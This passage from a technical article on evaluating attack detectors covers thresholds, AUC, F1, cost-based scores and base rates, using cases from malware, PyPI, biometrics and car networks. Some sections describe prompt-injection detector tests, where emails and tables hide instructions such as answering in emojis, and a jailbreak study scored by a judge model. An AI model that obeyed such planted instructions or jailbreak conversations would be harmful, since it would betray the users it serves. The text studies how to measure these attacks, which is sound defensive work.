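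Once the threshold is set, the evaluator should keep it fixed while measuring the attack. Choosing a new threshold after seeing the attacked inputs uses information the defender didn't have at the time, and it mixes the attacker's success with the defender's recovery. If the evaluator chooses the threshold with the best F1 on each test set, the clean and attacked scores come from two different detectors, and neither may be the one someone would deploy.

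Each attack result holds for only one threshold, so Li and colleagues ran the MalGuise attack separately at three allowed false-alarm rates when producing training examples for a defence. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) likewise tunes 37 detection systems to a false-alarm rate of about 1% before attacking them, then compares their detection rates under the worst combination of attacks.

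### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate and the area under the curve

Many papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of a detection rate. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

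AUC summarises how well the scores separate the two classes, but it averages over thresholds that no one would use. The part of the curve with a false-alarm rate below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. Suppose one detector catches 60% of malicious inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate, and its curve then runs in a straight line to the top right-hand corner. Its AUC is 0.795. Another detector catches only 10% at a 1% rate but 95% at a 20% rate. With straight lines between the points, its AUC is higher, at 0.880. In the running example, however, the second detector would have to flag 1,800 benign inputs to catch 95% of the malicious ones. At 90 false alarms, it would catch 100 malicious inputs, while the first detector would catch 600.

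AUC also doesn't show whether a given attack succeeded, because success depends on the input's label, which depends on the threshold. An attack could lower the scores of all malicious inputs and reduce AUC without pushing any of them below the threshold.

Montaruli and colleagues report the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate before and after an attack that rewrote the code of malicious packages without changing how they behave. The detection rate of their best ordinary detector fell from 95.27% to 24.30%. The attacked test set kept the same benign packages as the clean one, so the threshold that gave a 1% false-alarm rate on the clean set also gave 1% on the attacked set. Freezing the threshold and fixing the false-alarm rate give the same result in such a test, but they can give very different results if the benign inputs change too.

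### A frozen threshold on unfamiliar inputs

*Confidently Wrong* freezes each prompt-injection detector's threshold and then tests the detector on other kinds of text. One test uses what the paper calls hijack attacks, which are 150 emails and tables with an instruction hidden at the end, for example to answer in emojis or another language. The benign inputs are the same kinds of document without a hidden instruction. The paper also uses another benign set, NotInject, to measure what it calls over-defence. NotInject contains 339 harmless prompts with words that often occur in attacks. In addition to the three released detectors, the study tests a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, by having it judge whether a text contains an injection.

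| | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (large) | Prompt-Guard-2 (small) | Qwen as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Hijack attacks missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Harmless prompts with trigger words flagged | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

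All four detectors flag 1% of ordinary prompts, but ProtectAI-v2 flags harmless documents at 40 times that rate. The frozen threshold no longer holds the false-alarm rate at 1% because these documents differ from the prompts used to set it, not because an attacker changed them. A company that set its threshold on chat messages and then used the detector on email could have the same problem.

The separate rows also prevent a misleading comparison between ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2. Both miss the same share of hijack attacks, but ProtectAI-v2 flags nearly three times as many harmless documents. It catches only 30.7% of the attacks and flags harmless documents at an even higher rate. F1, calculated from the counts on the hijack test, is similar for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 (0.30) and the judge (0.32), even though Prompt-Guard-2 catches 46 attacks and flags 113 harmless documents,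 while the judge catches 29 and flags one.

The study also set new thresholds so that each released detector flagged only 1% of the harmless documents. The miss rate for hijack attacks then rose from 69.3% to 99.3% for ProtectAI-v2, from 69.3% to 96.0% for the larger Prompt-Guard-2, and from 96.7% to 100% for the smaller Prompt-Guard-2. Much of the detectors' apparent success at the frozen threshold had come from flagging documents in general, including harmless ones. Reporting only the miss rate at that threshold would have overstated how well they could catch attacks within the original false-alarm limit.

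The judge seems to have a different problem. Its AUC on the hijack test is 0.909, so its scores usually rank attacks above harmless documents, yet it misses 80.5% of the attacks at the frozen threshold. AUC alone doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that only the threshold is wrong, though that may be true. Given this AUC and the published result at the frozen threshold, the judge could detect anywhere from about 20% to about 92% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The table of re-tuned thresholds doesn't narrow that range because it covers only the three released detectors.

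### Lowering the threshold in the running example

Suppose the defender in the running example discovers the attack and lowers the threshold. The detector now catches 850 of the altered inputs instead of 600, but flags 720 benign inputs instead of 90.

| | Before the attack | Attacked, frozen threshold | Attacked, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 900 | 600 | 850 |
| FN | 100 | 400 | 150 |
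| FP | 90 | 90 | 720 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Precision | 0.909 | 0.870 | 0.541 |
| F1-score | 0.905 | 0.710 | 0.661 |

The defender has recovered 250 of the 300 lost detections, yet F1 falls from 0.710 to 0.661, so the recovery appears as a further loss when measured by F1. Under the break-even rule derived earlier, an F1 of 0.710 falls if each recovered detection brings, on average, more than 1.82 new false alarms. Here the recovery added 630 false alarms, or 2.52 per detection. F1 would have risen if the same recovery had produced fewer than 454.

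Whether 250 more detections justify 630 more false alarms depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which F1 doesn't measure. A bank might accept the extra false alarms to stop a theft, while a public mail service might not. The defender also has to handle false alarms on days without an attack, because the lower threshold still flags 8% of benign inputs.

The evaluation needs to include the middle column, which separates the attack's effect from that of the defender's response. The attack hid a net 300 malicious inputs and caused no false alarms. The response then recovered 250 and added 630 false alarms. From the first and last columns alone, a reader would see recall fall from 0.90 to 0.85 and false alarms multiply by eight, and could mistake this for a weak evasion attack with a strong side effect on benign inputs.

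The recovered recall of 0.85 may not last either. The attacker prepared those inputs for the old threshold and may have stopped altering each one as soon as it passed. The attacker can keep altering them to get past the new threshold, so the evaluator should freeze that threshold too and run the attack again.

### Hardening the detector

Instead of moving the threshold, a defender can retrain the detector on altered malware, which is called adversarial training. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports an early measurement of how this affects both kinds of error. The researchers used a neural network that classified Windows programs by the Windows functions they use. The attacker could add functions but not remove any. The researchers compared ordinary training with training on altered malware generated in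 several ways, including an earlier method by Grosse and colleagues. The table includes F1-scores calculated from the published rates.

| Training | False-alarm rate | Miss rate, unaltered malware | F1, unaltered files | Miss rate, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.2% | 8.1% | 0.919 | 99.7% |
| Most robust method | 11.8% | 5.7% | 0.915 | 35.0% |
| Grosse and colleagues' method | 4.3% | 14.0% | 0.904 | 69.3% |

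The most robust method made the detector miss less malware, altered or not, but flag more benign programs. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that altered malware resembles benign programs, so a detector that learns to flag it also flags more benign programs. The method of Grosse and colleagues produced fewer false alarms and more misses on unaltered files, so hardening doesn't always raise the false-alarm rate. The three detectors have nearly the same F1 on unaltered files.

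All three methods left the benign training files unaltered. Al-Dujaili and colleagues reasoned that the makers of harmless software don't want a detector to flag it. But a third party, such as a competitor, may want it flagged, and the altered photographs in the guard-model study came from such a party. Training only on altered malware doesn't expose the detector to attacks of that kind.

The 2018 comparison is also limited because its three detectors have different false-alarm rates. The hardened detector may catch some of the additional unaltered malware only because it flags more files, which a lower threshold could also have achieved. The large drop in misses under attack is much harder to explain this way. A fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold to produce the same false-alarm rate, so that any drawback of hardening would appear as fewer detections.

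Montaruli and colleagues made this comparison at a 1% rate. Hardening raised the detection rate on rewritten malicious packages from 24.30% to 86.81%, even though the researchers optimised a new set of attacks against the hardened detector. Detection of unaltered packages in the same collection stayed at about 95%, so on this evidence alone the added robustness appears to have no drawback.

A test on real uploads to PyPI gave a less flattering result. The results cover 122,396 package releases uploaded over 80 days, 354 of them malicious. They trained ten hardened detectors with different shares of the available rewritten packages. These are five of the results, including the ordinary detector:

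| Rewritten packages used in training | False alarms | Malicious releases detected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,210 | 242 | 0.268 |
| 10% | 1,219 | 223 | 0.248 |
| 20% | 1,210 | 246 | 0.272 |
| 50% | 1,218 | 237 | 0.262 |
| 100% | 1,219 | 146 | 0.170 |

With false alarms held almost constant, F1 ranks the detectors in the same order as the number of detections. Nine of the ten hardened detectors found fewer malicious releases than the ordinary one, and the one trained on all the rewritten packages found 96 fewer. The exception was the 20% version, which the researchers chose after seeing these results. It found six more disguised packages than the ordinary detector but two fewer undisguised ones, and this net lead of four could easily be luck.

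A later test supports the choice better. Both detectors were also trained on the earlier uploads, then tested on 37 days of uploads from the following year. The ordinary detector found 167 malicious releases with 786 false alarms, and the 20% version found 180 with 781. *REPLICANT* (2026) found a similar pattern for malware detectors, in which adversarial training lowered performance at first but slightly improved most detectors' results as malware changed over time.

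Other recent results show clearer losses. Nasr and colleagues found that adversarial training protected Magika, the file-type model Gmail uses, against changes to a few bytes but not against larger ones. They warn that even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions of users. In the vulnerability-detector study, the hardened version of Llama3.1-8B found only 24.7% of unaltered vulnerabilities, compared with 31.0% before hardening. It resisted attacks hidden in comments almost completely, but attacks that renamed variables succeeded on 89.6% of the vulnerabilities it detected, up from 43.5%.

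## Base rates, costs and single-number scores

The ordinary detector in the PyPI test found 68% of the malicious releases and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, but its F1 was only 0.268, mainly because malicious releases were rare. If one release in ten had been malicious, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have given an F1 of 0.77.

### One million inputs a day

Suppose the detector from the running example is used on a service that receives one million inputs a day, 0.1% of them malicious. Each day it classifies 1,000 malicious inputs, as many as in the test set, but 999,000 benign ones instead of 9,000.

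| | Test set, clean | Test set, attacked | In use, clean | In use, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 900 | 600 | 900 | 600 |
| FN | 100 | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| FP | 90 | 90 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 0.909 | 0.870 | 0.083 | 0.057 |
| F1 | 0.905 | 0.710 | 0.151 | 0.104 |

The same attack gets 300 more malicious inputs past the same detector in both settings, but F1 falls from 0.905 to 0.710 on the test set and only from 0.151 to 0.104 in use. Someone used to laboratory scores might dismiss the second drop as minor.

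Comparing percentage changes doesn't solve the problem. F1 falls by about a fifth on the test set and by almost a third in use. When false alarms far outnumber malicious inputs, they make up most of F1's denominator, so the score becomes nearly proportional to the number of detections.

Both precision and F1 follow from the base rate π, the recall R and the false-alarm rate f:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\pi R}{\pi + \pi R + (1-\pi) f}.$$

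The next table applies them to the running example, where f is 1% and the attack cuts R from 0.90 to 0.60.

| Base rate | Precision, clean | F1, clean | F1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.745 |
| 10% | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.710 |
| 1% | 0.476 | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| 0.1% | 0.083 | 0.151 | 0.104 |

To keep its clean F1 of 0.905 in deployment, the detector could raise at most 90 false alarms a day, or one for every 11,100 benign inputs.

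### The base-rate fallacy

In the example above, 92% of alarms are false because attacks are rare, even though the detector catches 90% of attacks and flags only 1% of harmless inputs. Someone who looks only at those two rates may conclude that an alarm almost certainly means an attack. Ignoring how rare attacks are in this way is called the base-rate fallacy.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for the base-rate fallacy and nine other pitfalls in 30 papers from leading security conferences. They judged the fallacy, a misreading of a measure that may be correct, to be fully present in 10% of the papers. A related pitfall, using unsuitable measures that describe performance badly, was at least partly present in more than half. In their example of the fallacy, a detector finds 99% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate, but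 because there are 100 benign inputs for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

Arp and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who wrote the 30 papers. Of the 49 who replied, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy is frequent in security papers, but only 46% thought it easy to avoid. The respondents had worked on just 13 of the 30 papers, so their views may not be typical.

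An experiment in the same study shows what an unsuitable measure can hide. The researchers combined 10,000 benign Android apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones, taken either from Chinese app markets or from Google Play itself. For DREBIN, one of the two malware detectors they tested, accuracy was 0.994 with the Chinese malware and 0.980 with the Google Play malware, which looks like a small loss. Recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846, so the detector missed about four times as much malware. It had partly learned to recognise where an app came from. F1 showed more of the loss than accuracy did, falling from 0.970 to 0.886. (The first of these F1-scores must contain a slip, because it is higher than both the recall and the precision of 0.968.)

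### When the attacker chooses the base rate

Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, made the argument about base rates much earlier, citing Axelsson (1999). They pointed out that a detector that catches every intrusion but has a false-alarm rate of 1% would still produce a huge number of false alarms in realistic conditions. They also noted that very small rates are hard to interpret. Few people can tell intuitively whether a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is much better than one of 0.5%. For the service with a million inputs a day, the lower rate means 999 false alarms instead of 4,995, and raises precision from 15% to 47%.

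Cárdenas and Baras recommend judging a detector by its detection rate and its precision. Their B-ROC curves plot the detection rate against one minus precision, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate because nobody knows the base rate exactly. The curves show what fraction of alarms would be false if, for example, attacks were ten times rarer than expected.

The attacker also partly controls the base rate. Suppose the attacker in the running example sends 10,000 altered inputs a day instead of 1,000, while the benign traffic stays the same. The detector catches 6,000, misses 4,000 and still raises 9,990 false alarms. F1 rises from 0.151 before the attack to 0.462, although the number of malicious inputs getting through has risen from 100 to 4,000 a day.

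Cárdenas and Baras treat this as a game between the attacker and the operator of an intrusion detector. In their example, the detector catches 75% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 50%. If a share p of events are attacks, an operator who ignores the detector and never investigates is wrong with probability p. An operator who investigates every alarm, and nothing else, is wrong with probability

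$$0.5\,(1-p) + 0.25\,p = 0.5 - 0.25\,p.$$

The two probabilities are equal at p = 0.4, so the detector is worth using only if attacks are more common than that. An operator who doesn't know p can ignore the detector a fifth of the time, at random, and follow it otherwise. The chance of an error is then 40% whatever p the attacker chooses. This guarantee is more useful against an attacker than an average at one assumed base rate. But it assumes that the attacker can't change the detection rate, and evasion attacks do change it.

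An attacker may want to make the evaluation measure as bad as possible, or may have another goal, such as avoiding detection. Most evasion attackers only want to avoid detection.

### Other scores on two attacks with equal F1

The two cases derived earlier are a simple test of whether replacing F1 with another single score is enough. F1 falls to 0.710 in both, with 300 extra misses in one and 545 extra false alarms in the other.

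The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true classes and the detector's labels. It is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Unlike F1, it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the shares of malicious and benign inputs that the detector labels correctly:

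$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

The third alternative, F2, is the member of the F-measure family with β = 2, which favours recall:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP}.$$

On the test set, the scores are:

| | Clean | 300 extra misses | 545 extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.905 | 0.710 | 0.710 |
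| MCC | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.690 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.795 | 0.915 |
| F2 | 0.902 | 0.640 | 0.813 |

The Matthews coefficient separates the two cases barely better than F1 does, and it is slightly higher for the one in which the attack succeeded. Although it takes true negatives into account, an evaluator can't tell from it which kind of error increased.

Balanced accuracy and F2 do separate them, because both give misses more weight. Balanced accuracy divides the misses by 1,000 malicious inputs and the false alarms by 9,000 benign ones, so a miss lowers it nine times as much as a false alarm. That ratio comes from how many inputs of each class the evaluator happened to collect, and nobody chose it for its practical meaning. F2's weight of 4 on misses was chosen deliberately, though few users could say why it should be 4.

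The same detection and false-alarm rates give very different results at a base rate of 0.1%. The 545 extra false alarms raised the false-alarm rate to 7.1%, which at this base rate would produce 70,485 false alarms a day from a million daily inputs.

| | Clean | Recall cut to 0.60 | False-alarm rate raised to 7.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.151 | 0.104 | 0.025 |
| MCC | 0.271 | 0.182 | 0.102 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.795 | 0.915 |
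| F2 | 0.302 | 0.206 | 0.060 |

The two F1-scores are no longer equal, and F2 now ranks the cases in the opposite order. Only balanced accuracy is unchanged, because it depends solely on the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. But it now gives one miss the same weight as 999 false alarms, up from nine, and almost no defender would knowingly choose that weighting.

The Matthews coefficient is inflated when attacks are too common in the test set. In the running example, the clean coefficient falls from 0.894 on the test set to 0.271 in use. Arp and colleagues recommend precision and recall for rare attacks, but warn that the pair can mislead if the test set contains an unrealistically large share of attacks. Yet they consider the Matthews coefficient more suitable for such cases. Their other recommendation, to discuss the number of false alarms in relation to the amount of benign traffic, deals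 with the problem directly.

### Expected cost

A defender who knows roughly how harmful each error is can add up the harm. If a miss costs c_miss and a false alarm costs c_FA, the total cost is

$$C = c_{\text{miss}} \cdot FN + c_{\text{FA}} \cdot FP.$$

Dividing the total cost by the number of inputs gives the expected cost per input, which Cárdenas and Baras describe as the most traditional way to handle rare attacks with a single measure. Their version can also include costs when the detector is right, such as the time needed to investigate a real intrusion.

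The table takes the cost of a false alarm as 1.

| | Clean | More misses | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, a miss costs 100 | 10,090 | 40,090 | 10,635 |
| Test set, a miss costs 1 | 190 | 490 | 735 |
| In use, a miss costs 100 | 19,990 | 49,990 | 80,485 |

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the extra misses on the test set cost far more in total than the extra false alarms. If the two errors cost the same, the extra false alarms cost more. They also cost more if the cost ratio stays at 100 but the base rate drops to 0.1%, because the higher false-alarm rate then applies to many more benign inputs.

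A defender may not know exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, but often only needs to know whether that number is above or below a break-even point. On the test set, the break-even point is 545 / 300, or 1.82 false alarms per miss. This equals 2/F1 − 1 at an F1 of 0.710, which is the relative weight implicitly given to a miss when F1 is the same in the two cases. In use, the break-even point is 60,495 / 300, or about 202. A ransomware infection might well do more harm than 202 false alarms, while a spam message in an inbox almost certainly would not.

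Cost is also better than F1 for measuring an evasion attack that leaves benign inputs alone, because the drop in F1 depends on how many benign inputs there are and the increase in cost does not. With a cost ratio of 100, the attack causes 300 extra misses both on the test set and in use, so it adds 30,000 to the cost in each.

The usual objection is that the costs are subjective. Cárdenas and Baras discuss a proposal by Gu and colleagues that tries to avoid choosing them, known as the intrusion detection capability. It is the share of the uncertainty about an input's true class that the detector's label removes:

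$$C_{ID} = \frac{I(C;A)}{H(C)},$$

where H(C) is the entropy of the true class C, a measure of uncertainty, and I(C;A) is the information that the label A gives about it. On the test set, it falls from 0.74 to 0.41 with the extra misses and to 0.51 with the extra false alarms. But Cárdenas and Baras show that this measure is itself an expected cost, with costs that depend on the base rate and on the detector's own error rates. It replaces a subjective choice that the evaluator can state with a hidden one that changes from detector to detector.

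A single score can therefore show which of the two cases is worse only if the evaluator states how many false alarms are as bad as one miss and how common malicious inputs are.

### A cost-based replacement for F1

Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues, in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, presented a score of this kind at a conference in 2024. Their Cscore uses precision P and recall R, which F1 users already report, together with the ratio r of the cost of a miss to that of a false alarm:

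$$C_{score} = \left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right) R + r\,(1 - R).$$

The first term equals FP / M and the second equals r · FN / M, where M is the number of malicious inputs. Cscore is therefore the total cost per malicious input, with the cost of one false alarm as the unit, so lower is better. With r = 100, the three test-set cases above score 10.09, 40.09 and 10.64.

The formula for this version has no term for the base rate, so according to the paper it doesn't depend on the base rate directly, but it does depend on it through precision. The clean detector's Cscore is 10.09 on the test set and 19.99 in use. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge that the data used to tune a real system should have the same mixture as its actual inputs.

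They tested the Cscore on five datasets: two of network intrusions, one of credit card transactions, one of phishing addresses and a private one of possible flaws in source code. They trained a standard classifier on each dataset, then compared the costs of using the threshold with the highest F1 and the threshold with the lowest Cscore, at cost ratios of 0.1, 1 and 10.

| Dataset | Saving, r = 0.1 | Saving, r = 1 | Saving, r = 10 |
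|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 (intrusions) | 64.1% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| Credit card fraud | 65.3% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| KDD Cup 99 (intrusions) | 66.7% | 0.0% | 47.7% |
| Phishing | 44.4% | 0.0% | 32.1% |
| Source code (private) | 85.9% | 17.2% | 21.4% |

The paper's headline figure, an average saving of 49%, covers the two columns with unequal costs. Only the last column is relevant to a defender who considers misses worse than false alarms, and its average saving is 33%. The text also attributes the largest saving, 86%, to a ratio of 10, but the published precision and recall confirm that it belongs to a ratio of 0.1, where false alarms are treated as worse than misses.

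On UNSW-NB15, with a missed attack weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the lower threshold cut the miss rate from 3.9% to 0.7% and reduced precision from 0.949 to 0.885. The total misclassification cost fell by more than half, but F1, calculated from these figures, also fell, from 0.955 to 0.936, so an evaluator who relied on F1 would have rejected the lower-cost threshold.

The savings are probably somewhat optimistic. The paper doesn't describe a separate test set for the comparison, and on the data used to choose the thresholds, the one chosen for lowest cost can't cost more than any other. The experiments support choosing a threshold by cost, but none of them involved evasion attacks, so an evaluator would still have to measure the misses under attack.

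### F1 and the Matthews coefficient in a jailbreak test

Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026), in *AVISE*, report both F1 and the Matthews coefficient for a classifier that decides whether an attack worked. The attacks were jailbreaks, conversations designed to get a language model to give harmful instructions that it should refuse to give. The researchers ran 25 scripted conversations on each of nine models, and the classifier, a small language model, judged every final answer. They then read the answers themselves and compared their verdicts with the classifier's. The positive class is "successful jailbreak", and the attacks were aimed at the nine models, not at the classifier.

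Far fewer attacks worked when the script stayed fixed than when another language model adapted the attacker's messages to the target's replies.

| | Adapted messages | Fixed script |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, according to the researchers | 108 of 225 | 19 of 225 |
| TP / FN | 101 / 7 | 16 / 3 |
| FP / TN | 12 / 105 | 44 / 162 |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| MCC | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Lempinen and colleagues attribute the lower scores with the fixed script to the many false positives and to F1's exclusion of true negatives. They consider the Matthews coefficient more suitable for that configuration because most of the results there are true negatives. But the coefficient fell almost as far as F1, and an evaluator would draw the same conclusion from either measure.

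Much of the fall in both scores comes from the base rate. If the judge had kept its original recall of 94% and false-alarm rate of 10% when only 19 attacks succeeded, F1 and the Matthews coefficient would both have been about 0.61. The rest of the fall comes from the judge getting worse, mainly because its false-alarm rate doubled to 21%. Its recall also fell, to 84%, but with only 19 successful jailbreaks that difference could be chance.

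False alarms from such a judge distort the measured success rate most when the attack rarely works. With adapted messages, the judge counted 113 successes when there were 108. With the fixed script, it counted 60 when there were 19, so the apparent success rate was 27% instead of 8%.

### Two error rates in biometrics

Face recognition systems face a similar problem when someone holds up a photograph or wears a mask to pass as another person. These are known as presentation attacks. ISO (2023) publishes an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, for testing the detectors meant to stop them and reporting the results. Evaluators who follow it report two rates:

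- APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. It corresponds to the miss rate.
- BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of genuine presentations that the detector labels as attacks. It corresponds to the false-alarm rate.

The false-positive rate and the false-negative rate are each calculated from only one class, so neither changes when attacks become rarer. A defender can later combine them with any base rate and cost ratio, which is impossible with a published F1 alone.

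In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) use the pair, following the standard's 2017 edition. Their attack places a sheet of glass in front of the camera to reflect another person's face from a tablet. They set each detector's threshold for a BPCER of 1% and measured how often it accepted the attack images as live faces.

| Detector | Accepted with the attack (APCER) | Accepted without the attack |
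|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 96.27% | 94.25% |
| DeepPixBiS | 79.80% | 89.75% |
| DeepFace | 87.60% | 95.00% |

The second column shows why an APCER needs a matching figure for genuine inputs. MobileNetV2 accepted the attacked images slightly more often than the unattacked ones, so it wasn't distinguishing between them. The detectors also rejected 5% to 10% of the unattacked images, well above the intended 1%, so their thresholds didn't carry over to these images. The "genuine" faces were photographs on a laptop screen, which a presentation attack detector should reject. The high APCERs may therefore reflect a general weakness against screens as much as the new attack.

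The current edition of the standard may partly combine the two kinds of error. According to ID R&D, which sells biometric software, it adds a mandatory measure for the whole recognition system, RIAPAR, which is the share of impostor attacks the system accepts plus the share of genuine users it rejects. The corresponding sum for the detector in the running example is 0.41 with the extra misses and 0.17 with the extra false alarms. Ranking detectors by this sum always gives the same order as ranking them by balanced accuracy. The sum gives a percentage point of either rate equal weight, so the relative weight of a single error of each kind depends on how many impostors and genuine users the system handles.

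## Checking a published claim of attack success

Most papers on evasion report a few scores and not the label of every input, so a reader can't build a transition table. But the reader can often work out the two confusion matrices, which are enough to catch many misleading claims. The check has four steps: finding the number of malicious and benign inputs in each test set, rebuilding the matrices for before and after the attack, comparing them, and estimating how much of the difference could be chance.

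### Rebuilding a matrix from scores

A reader who knows the class sizes has only two unknown cells left to find, as Fazekas and Kovács (2023) point out in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, because each class size fixes the sum of one row. Two suitable scores are then usually enough. With M malicious inputs, recall R and F1, the cells are

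$$TP = R \cdot M, \qquad FN = M - TP, \qquad FP = \frac{2TP}{F_1} - M - TP.$$

The last expression is the F1 formula solved for FP. The number of true negatives is the number of benign inputs minus FP. For the attacked detector in the running example, M is 1,000, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.710, so TP is 600 and FP is 1,200 / 0.710 − 1,600, or 90.1. The true count is 90, and the difference comes from rounding F1.

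Other pairs of scores work too. If a paper gives precision P instead of F1, then FP = TP (1/P − 1). If it gives accuracy and F1 but not recall, multiplying the test set's size by one minus the accuracy gives the total number of errors E, and

$$TP = \frac{F_1 \cdot E}{2\,(1 - F_1)}.$$

In the running example, an accuracy of 0.951 on 10,000 inputs means 490 errors, which together with the F1-score gives 599.8 true positives. The F1-score alone isn't enough to recover the confusion matrix, even when the class sizes are known, because that leaves one equation with two unknowns.

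Rounding can leave the number of false alarms uncertain. If a paper gave the recall and F1 above as 0.60 and 0.71, that number could be anything from 70 to 111. The confusion matrix is easier to reconstruct for a small test set because its cells must be whole numbers. For example, a detector tested on six malicious inputs can have a recall of 0.50 or 0.67 but not 0.60.

Fazekas and Kovács turned this constraint into a test. Their method searches for any whole-number matrix that has the stated class sizes and reproduces every published score within its rounding error. If none exists, either a score or the description of the experiment is wrong. This conclusion is certain and involves no statistics. Finding a matrix proves much less, since wrong scores can still fit some possible matrix. The free software package described in *mlscorecheck* (2023) runs the test and needs the scores, their rounding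 and a description of the test set.

That description must include how the researchers combined their results. Many papers split their data into several parts, test on each part in turn and report the average score. An average of F1-scores generally differs from the F1-score of the pooled counts, so the formulas above don't apply to it. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, found that a set of correct averaged scores failed the consistency test only when entered as the result of a single pooled test. They recommend keeping inconsistent reports separate from those that contain too little information to judge.

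The second group may be large. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, tried to recover both error rates from 21 articles on intrusion detectors that use or simulate quantum computing. Of the 15 articles whose methods they could read, only five yielded both rates, or at least ranges for them, for the same detector at the same setting. Obstacles in the other ten included missing class counts and summaries that gave only F1.

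A reader can calculate one of the two rates exactly even from a partial table. In one of the five articles, the row for benign traffic was complete, with 12 of 6,000 records flagged, so the false-alarm rate was 0.2%. The rows for attacks included only 3,985 of the stated 4,000 records. Eight of those were misses, so the detection rate is between 99.4% and 99.8%, depending on how many of the other 15 were detected.

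### A study that publishes its counts

*Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) gives readers much more information for checking its claims. It concerns the Controller Area Network (CAN), over which a car's electronic units exchange short messages called frames. Each frame carries up to eight bytes of data. An intruder with access to the network can send false frames, for example to make the speedometer show its maximum.

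Hossain and Moriano used ROAD, a dataset of traffic from a real car tested on rollers. Their version has 1,501,845 benign frames and 49,663 malicious ones, across six attack scenarios. They trained five detectors on 70% of the frames: a decision tree, three models that combine many trees (random forest, extra trees and XGBoost), and a neural network. Each detector labels a frame using only its eight data bytes.

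They then altered frames with three standard methods. FGSM takes a single step in the direction that most increases a neural network's error. BIM takes several smaller steps, and PGD does the same from a random starting point. Each byte, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by at most 1 in some tests and at most 5 in others. Hossain and Moriano calculated the changes on a neural network and reused them against the tree-based models. They altered both benign and malicious frames, and report two success rates. The first is the share of altered benign frames that a detector flags, and the second is the share of altered malicious frames that it misses. The second is an attacked miss rate, so it includes frames that the detector missed even before they were altered.

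The study deserves credit for publishing the class counts for each scenario and the numbers of misses and false alarms for every detector, attack and limit. The problems below would not be visible without these counts. The study also distinguishes between the two kinds of attack success. Its overall results before the attack pass the consistency check, since the published error counts reproduce all five Matthews coefficients to three decimal places.

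The number of altered frames is not reported, but it can be calculated by dividing the misses by the success rate. For example, four misses at a success rate of 0.667 means there were six altered frames. The table gives this number for every scenario, along with the decision tree's misses. The PGD column is for the larger limit.

| Scenario | Malicious frames | Altered (inferred) | Missed before | Missed, FGSM | Missed, PGD |
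|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random data (FA) | 1,061 | about 627 | 0 | 0 | 192 |
| Coolant temperature (MECTA) | 88 | 6 | 26 | 4 | 4 |
| Speedometer (MSA) | 17,221 | about 14,840 | 570 | 13 | 6,690 |
| Reverse light off (RLOFFA) | 10,605 | about 6,390 | 4,590 | 2,799 | 6,096 |
| Reverse light on (RLONA) | 15,195 | about 15,190 | 273 | 273 | 14,433 |
| Correlated signals (CSA) | 5,493 | 0 | not given | none | none |

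The altered sets are smaller than the originals because Hossain and Moriano discarded altered frames that broke the network's rules. They discarded every altered frame in CSA, so the absence of misses there isn't evidence of robustness.

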